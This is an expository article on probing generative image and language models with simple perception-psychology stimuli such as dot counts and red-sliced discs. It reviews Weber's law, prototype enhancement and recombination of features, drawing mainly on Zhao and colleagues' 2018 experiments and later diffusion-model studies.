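# Testing Generative Models with Simple Stimuli from Perception Psychology

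## Perception experiments and generative models: the background

A generative model, such as an image generator or a chatbot, is a computer program that produces new images, text or other data after training on many examples. Some researchers study these models with experiments borrowed from the psychology of perception. They choose pictures that one or two numbers can describe, such as a scatter of dots or a disc with a red slice, change one of those numbers, and measure the effect on the model's output. In such a test, called a *probe*, the experimenter sets one or a few simple properties of the training data, the input or the prompt, and records the response.

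Psychologists turned to controlled experiments on shape, colour and number because human vision is too complex to explain by examining the brain directly. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) applied the same strategy to image generators, which are hard to analyse for similar reasons.

### What psychophysics measures

Psychophysics is the study of how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus. Gustav Fechner gave the field its name and its basic methods in 1860, drawing on experiments by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber. In a typical experiment, a participant lifts two weights and has to pick the heavier one, even when unsure. The experimenter repeats this many times, varying the difference between the weights, and plots how often the participant picks the second one. This gives an S-shaped curve called the *psychometric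 function*, which is steeper for more precise participants. If the curve is shifted to one side, the participant is biased, and two weights feel equal to them when they are not. Since participants never have to explain their choices, the same procedure works on monkeys, bees and computer programs.

Simple stimuli make the answers interpretable. Two photographs differ in so many ways that any of them could explain a change in the response, whereas two grey patches can differ in brightness alone. Testing only with photographs can also leave faults in a model unnoticed. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, examined a standard model of the visual cortex with the parameters that best matched human ratings of distorted photographs. The model failed to reproduce cross-masking, an elementary effect in which a background pattern makes a pattern laid over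 it harder to see, especially when the two are alike. The photographs contained too few clear cases of the effect for the fitted model to capture it. Artificial patterns revealed the fault and guided the repair, and the repaired model still did well on the photographs.

However, simplifying stimuli can change the results. In *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, deep networks that learned only from simplified search displays performed differently from networks that learned from natural images. A finding obtained with dots may therefore be partly specific to dots.

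### Number and Weber's law

Much of the work on generative models concerns *numerosity*, the number of items that an observer perceives, or a model generates, in a display, without using symbols. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara, 2021) reviews evidence that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects can discriminate numerosities.

People recognise sets of one to about four items quickly and almost without error, an ability psychologists call *subitizing*. With more than four items and no time to count, they estimate, and their estimates vary. Psychologists disagree about whether subitizing needs a separate mechanism. In *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) gave people a second task that took up their attention. Accuracy fell severely even for small sets, which is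 evidence against an automatic small-number system. Lorenzi and colleagues also note that an approximate system might make such small errors on three or four items that its output looks exact. For the same reason, a model that is nearly perfect up to four items and unreliable above that does not necessarily contain two mechanisms.

Under *Weber's law*, the smallest difference an observer can notice is a constant proportion of the starting amount. Performance depends on the ratio of the two quantities being compared, so telling 10 dots from 12 should be as hard as telling 100 from 120, and much easier than telling 100 from 102.

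The *Weber fraction* puts a number on this. It is the relative difference that an observer needs to tell two quantities apart at a fixed level of accuracy, so a smaller fraction means a more precise observer. In its simplest form it is a threshold. *Why do we differ in number sense?* gives the example of a person who can just tell 5 items from 7 and whose Weber fraction is therefore (7 − 5) / 5 = 0.4. Most dot-comparison studies instead estimate the fraction, written w, from all of a person's answers. The reasoning runs as follows:

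- A display of n dots produces an internal estimate that varies from one presentation to the next. The estimates form a bell curve with mean n and standard deviation w × n.
- The observer compares two such estimates and picks the larger.
- The difference between the estimates has mean n₁ − n₂ and standard deviation w√(n₁² + n₂²). The observer answers correctly whenever this difference has the right sign.

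The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015), in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, give the formula in an equivalent form; the system in their title is the hypothetical mental faculty behind such estimates. Take w = 0.22. For 10 dots against 12, the quantity in brackets is 2 / (0.22 × 15.6), or 0.58, and the observer is right 72% of the time. For 100 against 120, both the difference and the spread are ten times larger, so the result is again 72%. For 100 against 102 it is about 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

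Another account fits nearly the same data. If the mind places numbers on a logarithmic scale, with the same amount of noise everywhere, large numbers crowd together and performance again depends on the ratio between the numbers. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from behaviour alone, and the same difficulty arises whenever someone infers a model's mechanism from its errors.

Estimates of the human Weber fraction (w) vary between studies. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* puts the average for educated adults between 0.11 and 0.15. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, collected 47 samples of young adults and found a mean of 0.22, with values from 0.09 to 0.61. By the formula above, those extremes correspond to 92% and 58% correct answers when people compare 10 dots with 12. Much of the variation was related to how researchers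 drew the dots. The mean was 0.18 with one popular test program and 0.29 with methods that controlled several visual properties at once. Calling a model's Weber fraction "human-like" therefore means little unless people took the same test. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave 40 people and 144 neural networks the same comparison task on the same kind of dot pictures.

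Weber's law is not exact for people either. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, 36 participants estimated the number of dots in displays that lasted half a second. Their estimates of 60 dots had a standard deviation of 4.2 when the displays ranged from 50 to 70 dots, 6.8 when they ranged from 40 to 80, and 8.4 when they ranged from 30 to 90. Within each range, the spread of estimates did not grow in proportion to the number of dots. This agrees with the conclusion of *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber’s law?* (Testolin and McClelland, 2020), which re-examined two well-known data sets.

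Dot displays also confound number with other quantities. A display with more dots usually has more coloured area, a longer total outline, and either a denser or a wider arrangement. No experimenter can hold all of these constant while changing the number, so an observer can often answer correctly without using number. Lorenzi and colleagues describe an experiment on bees that had learned a conventional number task. Further controls showed that the bees relied on continuous quantities like these, even though their behaviour had the usual signatures of numerical cognition.

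### Averages and prototypes

An *ensemble judgement* is a judgement about a whole set, such as its average size or the proportion of one colour. The classic demonstration is Ariely's *Seeing Sets* (2001). According to *Value associations bias ensemble perception*, observers saw up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second and then judged whether a test circle was larger or smaller than the average. They judged the average to within about 4%, but could not reliably say whether a particular circle had been in the set. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib's review *Ensemble Perception* (2018) extends the idea from simple features to high-level social information.

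The *prototype effect* comes from research on how people form categories. After studying a group of similar examples, people tend to accept the group's average as a member more readily than the examples they studied, even though they never saw the average. Like the ensemble results, this suggests that observers keep a summary of a set and lose detail about its members. Experimenters can compare a generative model directly with people by leaving the average out of the training images and counting how often the model produces it.

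### What a generative model learns

Statisticians describe the training images as random draws from a probability distribution, p(x), in which some images are common, others are rare, and most arrangements of pixels are practically impossible. A generative model learns its own distribution, q(x), from those images and draws from it to produce new ones. The closer q(x) is to p(x), the more successful the training has been.

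The training data do not determine what q(x) should be. Suppose that images differ only in twenty yes-or-no attributes. There are about a million combinations, and a realistic data set may contain only a small fraction of them. The data do not show which of the missing combinations are possible but absent by chance and which never occur, so that distinction has to come from the learning algorithm. The algorithm's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions by which it goes beyond its training data. When a statistician fits a bell curve to people's heights, the main assumption, that heights follow a bell curve, is explicit. In a deep network, the assumptions arise from the network's layout, the quantity that training minimises and the procedure that adjusts the weights, and nobody can yet write down their combined effect.

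Researchers cannot inspect q(x) directly either. Even an image of 64 by 64 pixels, each black or white, has more than 10¹²⁰⁰ possible versions, so a list of their probabilities would be useless even if someone could make one. Researchers can draw samples and look at them, but Zhao and colleagues observed that there is no generally accepted measure of how close two distributions over images are. They therefore reduced each image to a *probing feature*, a measurable property such as the number of objects, their size or the share of red. The *feature distribution* is how often each value occurs, written p(z) for the training images and q(z) for the generated ones. Both are histograms that can be compared side by side.

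What an experimenter can test depends on the type of model.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The trained generator produces sample images but does not assign an explicit probability to a given image, and the standard design includes no method for recovering the random numbers that would produce an existing image. Experimenters therefore measure the features of the generated images.

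A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each image into a short, noisy code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. An experimenter can draw samples from the model, or feed in a chosen picture and examine its code with a *readout*, a simple classifier or regression trained on the model's internal activity. The experimenter can also limit the code's *encoding capacity*, the amount of information it can carry, which is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

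*Diffusion models* are trained by adding random noise to images and having the network learn to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Many text-to-image systems work this way. Researchers can train small diffusion models from scratch on simple pictures and examine the intermediate steps, but for large commercial systems they usually have only the prompt and the finished image.

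A *language model* learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Simple stimuli must be given to it as text, for instance as a list of lengths to average. It also responds in text, but with some models researchers can also see the probability of each possible next token, which is a finer measure than a single answer. A *vision-language model* adds an image encoder, so it can answer questions about a picture in words and take almost the same test as a person. This tests how well it judges pictures, not how well it draws them, and a wrong answer may come from the image encoder, the language model or the wording of the question.

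### Where a simple stimulus can enter

Putting the stimulus into the training set gives the experimenter the most control. If every training image contains six dots, any other number in the output comes from the model rather than the training data. However, each condition requires a new training run, which in practice limits the method to small models.

Experimenters can test a trained model by varying its input image. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) treats vision-language models as observers. It uses small patches of visual noise, each filtered to a chosen level of detail, to find how much contrast a model needs at each level. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of images for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. The models'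 agreement with people varied across the three judgements, and no model matched people consistently on all of them.

The prompt is the remaining input. For a text-to-image system it is often the only one. For example, the experimenter requests seven apples and counts the apples in the image. For a vision-language model the prompt can also cause errors, because rewording it can change the answer even when the picture stays the same. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) varies both the picture and the prompt. A program draws 25 illusions from a few parameters, such as the length and angle of the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure (two lines with arrowheads or tails at their ends), and adds a reversed and a control version of each. The models receive these pictures with different instructions. Such comparisons matter because famous illusions and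 their explanations are widely available online, so a model could repeat the textbook answer without measuring anything in the picture.

The conclusions a test can support also depend on whether it examines a learning algorithm or a single trained model. A learning algorithm takes in a data set and returns a trained model. To test the algorithm, researchers have to change the data set, train again and check that the result does not depend on one random starting point. Testolin and colleagues varied the size and starting weights of their 144 networks for this reason. A test of one trained model supports conclusions only about that model. Suppose that a commercial image generator draws six apples when the prompt specifies seven. Captions with the word "seven" may have been rare or wrong in its training data, or the algorithm may distinguish neighbouring numbers poorly whatever the data. Without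 access to the training set, nobody can tell from the output which explanation is correct.

### Three views

Researchers interpret the results of these probes in three ways. Some hold that the probes reveal a learner's own inductive bias, because when the experimenter knows the training distribution exactly, the difference between p(z) and q(z) comes from the algorithm. Others hold that a human-like number sense emerges from learning under limited capacity, with no built-in faculty for number, and they cite networks that learn from unlabelled dot pictures, like those of Testolin and colleagues. Sceptics answer that the results depend on the stimuli and the set-up, and that we can learn little from them about large models. Researchers also disagree about which variable a model tracks, since total outline or area can stand in for number, and about whether a human-like pattern of errors is evidence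 of a human-like mechanism. Reliability is also in dispute, because another random seed, setting or way of counting the dots might give a different result. The last question is *transfer*, that is, whether a result from simple stimuli correctly predicts behaviour on natural images or in large pretrained models.

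## Designed training sets: what a model generates when one feature is fixed

Much of the evidence that simple probes reveal a learner's own bias comes from experiments that Zhao and colleagues at Stanford presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They trained GANs and VAEs, then the leading image generators, on specially designed sets of images. Diffusion models have since overtaken both, so the results describe an earlier generation of learners, but the method works on any generator that an experimenter can train on a chosen set of images.

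### How the method works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a *feature function*, written φ, that turns an image into a value. One such function counts the objects in the image.
2. Build a training set in which this value follows a known distribution, p(z), and let the other properties vary at random.
3. Train a new model on the images alone.
4. Generate a large number of images with the trained model.
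5. Apply φ to each generated image. The results form q(z).
6. Compare q(z) with p(z).

Zhao and colleagues chose features that psychologists had already studied in people and that a person or a program could score reliably. Three human judges scored the number and shape of objects, and programs measured colour, size and location. Standard image-quality scores such as the Fréchet Inception Distance are computed similarly, but in place of φ they use the internal activity of a classifier trained for another purpose. Such a score gives a single number for the difference between real and generated images. Two histograms of dot counts, one for each set of images, also show how the sets differ, for example whether the model draws too many dots or too few.

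A difference between q(z) and p(z) could result from too little training data. To exclude this explanation, Zhao and colleagues used between 100,000 and 1 million training images and let the features take at most 500 values or combinations of values. In the least favourable case, 100,000 images over 500 values, each value has about 200 examples, and the sampling error is typically about 7% of the value's frequency. With a million images, it is about 2%. When every training image has the same value, there is no sampling error. Counting the values in the training set would therefore recover p(z) almost perfectly, but the generative models trained on the same images did not recover it.

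However, data are plentiful only after φ has reduced each image to one value, and the model receives pixels, not that value. Six dots of random colour and position can form far more than a million pictures, and the model has to learn from the examples that the number of dots stays constant while everything else changes. One of the conference's referees made a related point about the paper by Zhao and colleagues, noting that with unlimited data and unlimited network size, all the algorithms in the study would reproduce the training distribution exactly. The experiments therefore measure what a network of limited size learns from a finite set of pictures. The result still counts as inductive bias, because the algorithm learns "about six dots" even though "always six dots" describes the training images better.

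### Training on a single value

Engineers can test an audio filter by sending one click through it and recording the output, called the filter's impulse response. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the term for their experiments, where a training set with a single feature value corresponds to the click, and the *impulse response* is the spread of values that the trained model generates.

The simplest images contained a fixed number of dots with random colours and positions and no overlaps. After training on images of six dots, the model generated images with four to nine. The counts centred on six, with a slight tendency to overshoot. The same test with CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders, gave a similar pattern. These scenes are harder to generate, so the training sets contained only one, two or three objects per image. According to Zhao and colleagues, both GANs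 and VAEs typically produce two to five objects after training on three.

The counts varied more when the training number was larger, and each curve fell off more gently above the training number than below it. Zhao and colleagues compared these curves with older data from monkeys that judged whether two displays contained the same number of items. The monkeys' curves had both properties too, but the monkeys were recognising a number, whereas the models were producing one. The comparison also uses only the general shape of the curves, with no Weber fraction for the models, so it doesn't show whether the spread grew in proportion to the number, as Weber's law requires.

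To test colour, Zhao and colleagues drew discs on a white background. Each disc had a red part of a chosen size and three other random colours that contained no red. The program then swapped two random slices of equal angle, four times, so that the red could lie in several pieces. Each training set fixed the red share at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, while the size and position of the disc varied freely. For every training set, the red shares of the generated discs formed a bell curve around the training value. The curves were narrower at 10% and 90% than in between, and they were symmetric, unlike the curves for dots.

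Further training sets fixed either the radius or the location of the disc and varied the other features. The models reproduced the fixed radius or location quite closely, with much sharper curves than for the share of red. Errors in radius tended towards larger discs, while errors in location were about equally common in both directions.

The shape of the error depends on the feature, which is evidence against the models adding the same kind of random error to everything. An experimenter therefore cannot measure the response for one feature and assume it holds for another. The shape may differ because number and radius cannot fall below zero but have room to grow, whereas a disc near the centre of an image can shift as easily to the left as to the right.

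### Training on two values

Suppose now that half the training discs are 30% red and the other half 90%. If the two halves affect the model separately, its output should be the average of what it generates after training on each value alone. In symbols, let h_v(z) be the impulse response for the training value v. The prediction is

q(z) = Σ_v p(v) h_v(z),

which in this example is ½h₃₀(z) + ½h₉₀(z). Zhao and colleagues call this the *convolution effect*, again after signal processing, where a linear filter responds to a complicated signal with the sum of its responses to the parts. Strictly speaking, a convolution uses the same response at every value. The curves for red vary in width, so "weighted average of the separate responses" is a more exact description.

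When the training discs were either 30% or 90% red, the prediction was very accurate. The model generated two separate groups of discs, each spread around one of the training values. In a blog post about the work, Zhao and colleagues give 10% and 50% as another example.

With 30% and 40% red, the prediction failed. The model produced a single group of discs, most often about 35% red, a share that never occurred in the training set. The blog post describes the same result for 40% and 50%, with outputs clustered around 45%. Zhao and colleagues also report that models trained on images with two or four objects generate three most often. The researchers named this effect *prototype enhancement*, after the prototype effect in people.

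A sceptic might suspect that the single peak is only blur. Two wide bell curves that stand close together can add up to one hump, with no special preference for the middle. Whether they do depends on the distance between them. As Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, explain, an equal mixture of two bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres lie more than two standard deviations apart. *The modes of a mixture of two normal distributions* gives the same rule along with the formula for the mixture:

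f(x) = (0.5 / (√(2π) σ)) · [ exp(−(x − μ₁)² / 2σ²) + exp(−(x − μ₂)² / 2σ²) ],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centres and σ is the standard deviation.

This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards outside it. If two centres are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a dip. If the centres are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the sum has a peak.

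The centres here are 10 percentage points apart. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the peaks merge only if their centres are at most 8 points apart, so the average of the two responses should still have two peaks. The table gives the results for several illustrative standard deviations. Each value is the percentage of generated discs per percentage point of red.

| Standard deviation of each response | At 30% and at 40% red | At 35% red | Predicted shape |
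|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.7 | 3.3 | two peaks, deep dip |
| 4 points | 5.2 | 4.6 | two peaks, shallow dip |
| 5 points | 4.5 | 4.8 | one broad, flat peak |
| 6 points | 4.2 | 4.7 | one broad peak |

The argument depends on the true standard deviation, since the dip is already shallow at 4 points and gone at 5, and the paper's plots allow a rough check. In Zhao and colleagues' plot of the convolution prediction for 30% and 40% red, the vertical scale goes up to 6, in the same units as the table. Two curves of that height have a standard deviation of a little over 3 points, so the prediction should have a clear dip, with a value of about 4 at 35%. The scale for the observed curve goes up to 7.5. Axis marks are a crude guide to a curve's height, but these agree with the written description that the output was more concentrated around the mean than convolution predicts. Blur could produce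 a single peak if the responses were wide enough, but that peak would be low and broad, and blur could not make the output narrower than the average of the separate responses.

This also answers part of an objection from the referee who had pointed out the role of unlimited data, and who asked Zhao and colleagues how much of the observed spread came from measurement error and how much from the model. For a single training value the objection is serious, because an imprecise scoring program would widen the curve even if the model drew every disc correctly. In the two-value test, the same imprecision has already widened the separate responses, so the prediction includes it. Random measurement error cannot pull two groups of discs together. The merging of 30% and 40% red is therefore better evidence of a bias in the learner than the spread around 30% alone.

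The result for numbers is weaker evidence, because counts are whole numbers and neighbouring responses overlap heavily. For example, a model trained on images of two objects might draw two objects 60% of the time and three 30% of the time. After training on four, it might draw four objects 45% of the time and three 25% of the time. Averaging these invented figures gives 30% of images with two objects, 27.5% with three and 22.5% with four. If the responses were slightly wider, overlap alone would make three the most common count. The pair of 40% and 50% red has a similar weakness, because responses are wider near the middle of the scale. The pair of 30% and 40% is the more demanding test.

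Like GANs and VAEs, diffusion models can fill gaps of this kind. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes them generating samples between separate clusters of their training data.

### Testing one feature at a time

An experimenter who changes only the share of red must assume that the size and position of the discs make little difference to the result. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption with training sets that contained three values of one feature in equal parts. For red, the values were 30%, 40% and 90%, so two were close together and the third was far from both. They did the same with three radii and three locations.

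They then varied how closely size and location were tied to the share of red. At one extreme, each share of red came with a single setting of size and location, so all the discs with 30% red had the same size and location. At the other, each share came with 50 random settings. The distribution of red stayed the same throughout, with a third of the discs at each value. If the models treat red independently of size and location, the distribution of red they generate should also stay the same.

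The curves for red, size and location stayed roughly the same as the other features became more varied, from 1 setting to 50. They widened only slightly, though some separate peaks began to merge. Zhao and colleagues take the merging as support for their account of prototype enhancement, since wider responses bring neighbouring values effectively closer together.

The widening also means that an impulse response depends to some extent on the rest of the training set, not only on the learning algorithm, so a width measured on discs of many sizes may be too large for discs of one size. The finding covers only three features of one kind of picture, and Zhao and colleagues name the interaction of larger groups of features as an open problem. By independence, they also mean something about the distribution of each feature taken separately. Which combinations of features a model generates depends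 strongly on how many combinations it was trained on.

### Does the share of red follow Weber's law?

The curves for red were narrow at both ends of the scale. Zhao and colleagues call this consistent with Weber's law, but the law predicts a narrow curve only at the low end. Under Weber's law, the spread is proportional to the quantity itself, so the curve for 90% red should be nine times as wide as the curve for 10% red, and the widest of the five. Their example, that a change from 10% to 12% red is easier to notice than a change from 40% to 42%, fits the law but comes from the lower half of the scale.

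A standard check would show the mismatch. *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (2024) applies this check to the counting errors of image generators and other models, plotting the logarithm of the spread of responses against the logarithm of their average. If Weber's law holds, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For the share of red, they would rise until the middle of the scale and then fall.

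A ratio rule based on the smaller part of the disc does fit. If the spread is proportional to that part, the curves at 10% and 90% red should be equally narrow, because the smaller part is 10% of the disc in both cases. This keeps the idea behind Weber's law but applies it to the red part when red covers less than half the disc, and to the rest when red covers more. The rule is slightly awkward for these discs because the part that is not red consists of three colours.

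Another possible explanation, which does not involve ratios, is that errors have less room near the ends of the scale because a share cannot be less than 0% or more than 100%. Suppose a disc consists of n small patches and the model colours each patch red with probability z, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the red share is then √(z(1 − z)/n), which is largest at z = 50% and shrinks towards both ends. Real generators do not colour patches independently, but many other processes on a scale with two ends would give a similar shape.

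The table compares the three rules. The figures are illustrative standard deviations in percentage points, scaled so that each rule gives 4 points at 50% red.

| Share of red in training | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's law on the amount of red | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Ratio rule on the smaller part | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Scale with two ends (independent patches) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

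The result at 90% rules out the first row. Both symmetric rules are consistent with narrow curves at the two ends. Choosing between them would require the curves' standard deviations, but Zhao and colleagues show the curves without stating these. Training sets with 2% or 98% red would separate the rules more clearly. On the same scaling, the deviation there is about 0.16 points under the ratio rule and about 1.1 under the patch model.

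The scoring program might also contribute to the pattern. It classifies a pixel as red by comparing its red component with its green and blue ones, and it may classify a blurred pixel on the border between red and another colour as either red or not red. After the random swaps, a disc that is half red will usually have more of these borders than one that is almost all red or has almost no red, so measurement error could also be greatest at middle proportions of red.

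So the disc experiment is poor evidence that these models follow Weber's law as people do. The dot experiments fit the law better, at least roughly, because the spread grew with the number of dots. The number of dots also has no fixed upper limit near the tested values, so the ends of the scale matter less. This doesn't weaken the claim that the models have a bias, because their output differs from the training data in a regular way, whichever rule describes the difference.

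### Do different models agree?

Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests on models with two training objectives, GAN and VAE, and two network layouts, to check whether the merging of 30% and 40% red was a quirk of one program. A *convolutional* network scans the whole image with the same small filters, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A *fully connected* network links each unit to every unit in the next layer and doesn't build in that assumption.

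The fully connected versions also differed in other settings. The GAN received random yes-or-no inputs, while the convolutional GAN received random numbers from a bell curve. The VAE had three times the usual weight on the part of its objective that limits the information in its code, and it started with a learning rate 50 times higher. Zhao and colleagues looked for agreement across very different set-ups, and changing several things together is an efficient way to do that. But if two versions had disagreed, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

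They found qualitatively similar behaviour in all four versions, but they print more evidence for some than for others. The tests with a single share of red, radius or location, the two-value tests and the independence tests appear for all four. The tests with numbers of dots and CLEVR objects appear only for the two convolutional versions, so the result that most resembles research on number sense in animals and people has the narrowest support.

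In their blog post, Zhao and colleagues say that most of their results are similar for recurrent models, which build their output piece by piece, and for different network sizes and amounts of training data. But the paper compares network sizes, from 3 million to 24 million parameters, only for combinations of features, so it does not show directly that the spread around six dots would also occur in a larger network.

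Two referees questioned the agreement across the four set-ups. One told Zhao and colleagues that four were few for such a general claim and asked whether it would extend to other kinds of model. The other found it very surprising that such different networks gave the same results, and suspected hidden biases in the method or the data sets. That suspicion is reasonable, because the set-ups had much in common. Their agreement makes it unlikely that GAN training or convolution alone causes the effects, but all four learned from the same kinds of pictures and had their output scored by the same procedures. All four were also neural networks of limited size, trained by small repeated adjustments to their weights. Any of these shared factors could cause the effects.

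Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and their first open question is which ingredient produces the behaviour. One referee considered the lack of a hypothesis a fundamental weakness. It is a weakness for someone who wants to improve a generator, because the results do not show what to change. But we don't need to know the cause to support the narrower claim that learners add something of their own to the data. It is enough that the output differs from a known training distribution in a way that measurement error cannot explain, which seems to be the case when the shares of red are close together.

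### Newer models

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* that diffusion models also fail the single-value test. They took a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits and trained it further on 5,050 photographs, each showing a hand with exactly five fingers. One program discarded generated images that were too distorted to count, and another counted the fingers in the rest. About 11% to 16% of all generated images showed a clear hand with the wrong number of fingers.

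The differences within this range came from the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. The slow standard method, with 1,000 steps, had the lowest error rate. Faster methods with 25 to 100 steps gave rates of about 13% to 16% with the same trained network. A diffusion model's impulse response depends on both the network and the sampler, so researchers need to test more than one sampler before attributing it to what the network has learned.

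Fu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model from scratch on 30,000 simple pictures, each containing at least one shape and at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. The model broke these rules in 0.6% of the images it generated with 1,000 sampling steps, and in up to 3.8% of those it generated with 25. These low error rates are not comparable with the results of a GAN that draws between four and nine dots instead of six. The picture rules involve only zero or one shape of each kind, and the GANs and VAEs of 2018 were also more precise with small numbers.

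Models trained on natural photographs can closely match how often features appear in their training data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models and a GAN, BigGAN, on the training portion of CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses or wavy hair. They then compared how often a classifier found each attribute in real and generated images. For their large diffusion model, the average difference was as low as 0.7 percentage points for clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, but at least 3.3 points for attributes that come in degrees, such as "young". Zhang and colleagues explain that many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line for attributes of the second kind, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

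The model may still produce the kind of spread found with dots and discs even if this measure shows only a small difference. If generated smiles vary slightly more than real ones in both directions, about as many faces cross the line between smiling and not smiling one way as the other, so the proportion of smiling faces barely changes. Measuring smiles on a continuous scale would reveal the wider variation.

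BigGAN shifted the attributes considerably more than the large diffusion model did, although their image-quality scores were similar. A smaller diffusion model also shifted them more than the large one. At least on portraits, the size of the bias depends on the type of model and how large it is, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that all learners behave alike.

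## Values and combinations absent from training

The experiments with one fixed feature measure how closely a model reproduces values in its training images. Experimenters can also leave out values or combinations on purpose. Suppose the training images show red circles, blue circles and red squares, with sizes in whole pixels from 5 to 20. A model that generates only these three kinds of object has memorized the combinations, while one that also generates blue squares has recombined a familiar colour with a familiar shape. Drawing a circle of 12.5 pixels is interpolation, and drawing one of 25 pixels is extrapolation. The *coverage* of a training set is the share of possible colour and shape combinations it contains, which here is three out of four, or 75%.

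### New combinations from GANs and VAEs

Zhao and colleagues tested their GANs and VAEs on combinations too. They compared the set of combinations in the training images, T, with the set that the trained model generated, G, using two measures:

- *Recall* is the share of training combinations that the model generates, |T ∩ G| / |T|.
- *Precision* is the share of generated combinations that occur in the training images, |T ∩ G| / |G|.

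A model that learns from 20 combinations and generates all of them plus 5 others has a recall of 100% and a precision of 80%. High recall and high precision together indicate memorization, and lower precision means the model generates new combinations. To keep scoring errors out of G, the researchers counted a combination only if it was at least a tenth as frequent in the output as each training combination was in the training set. This threshold is 1% of the output with 10 training combinations and 0.1% with 100.

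The discs had five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five shares of red, which makes about 2,000 combinations. Each training set used between 10 and 400 of them, chosen at random. A second test used images of three handwritten digits, from 000 to 999, and its training sets included 10 to 160 of these 1,000 numbers.

When trained on 10 to 20 combinations, the models memorized them almost exactly. With more combinations, recall stayed very high but precision fell. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 100 combinations to start producing new ones, which is 5% of the possible discs and 10% of the possible numbers.

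The spread around single values described earlier could produce new combinations, but it would do so with 10 training combinations as well as with 100. For example, if a disc that should be 30% red comes out closer to 50%, the scoring program records a new combination. If one disc in nine shifts to a particular neighbouring value, the resulting combination passes the threshold with either training set, because the threshold falls in proportion to the frequency of each training combination. Such errors could add up only where several training combinations lie next to the same missing one, which is more likely with 400 than with 100.

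The researchers also used CLEVR scenes with two objects. The smaller design combined four pairs of shapes with four pairs of colours, except that one pair of shapes, a torus and a cone, appeared in only one of the colour pairs. The larger design had nine pairs of shapes and nine of colours, and the restricted shapes appeared in two of the colour pairs. The model rarely or never drew the restricted shapes in other colours after training on the smaller design, but drew them in all nine colour pairs about equally often after training on the larger one. The designs covered similar shares of the possible combinations, 13 of 16 (81%) and 74 of 81 (91%), so the number of combinations seems to matter more than their share. However, the restricted shapes also had two colour pairs in the larger design and only one in the smaller.

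The trained model roughly preserved the overall (*marginal*) frequency of the restricted shapes but spread them across more colour pairs. Suppose these shapes make up 9% of the training images, split evenly between two colour pairs at 4.5% each. The model would still draw them in about 9% of its images, with about 1% in each of the nine colour pairs.

Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results on the discs, and halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that low precision is inherent in GANs and VAEs. Whether it is a fault depends on the purpose. In language, for example, some words can follow only certain others, so a model that recombines words freely makes mistakes.

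These models also received no instructions. They were trained to match the training distribution, so any new combination they produced departed from it. Later experimenters mostly trained *conditional* models, which receive a description of the desired image along with the noise. If the training images included no blue squares and the model draws one on request, the new combination counts as a success.

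### Requesting an unseen combination

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained conditional diffusion models on pictures of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. A three-digit code specified these properties in place of a caption. The training set contained four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. The researchers then asked the models to generate the other four.

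A request's *concept distance* is the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest training class. A small red triangle is at distance 1, because changing its size or its shape gives a training class. A small blue triangle is at distance 2. The model learned the classes in order of distance. It first drew the training classes correctly, then blue objects at distance 1 around the 20th pass through the training data, and finally small blue triangles around the 40th. Up to the 10th pass, its output was mostly red, the more common colour in training. With background colour as a fourth property, the order was the same up to distance 3.

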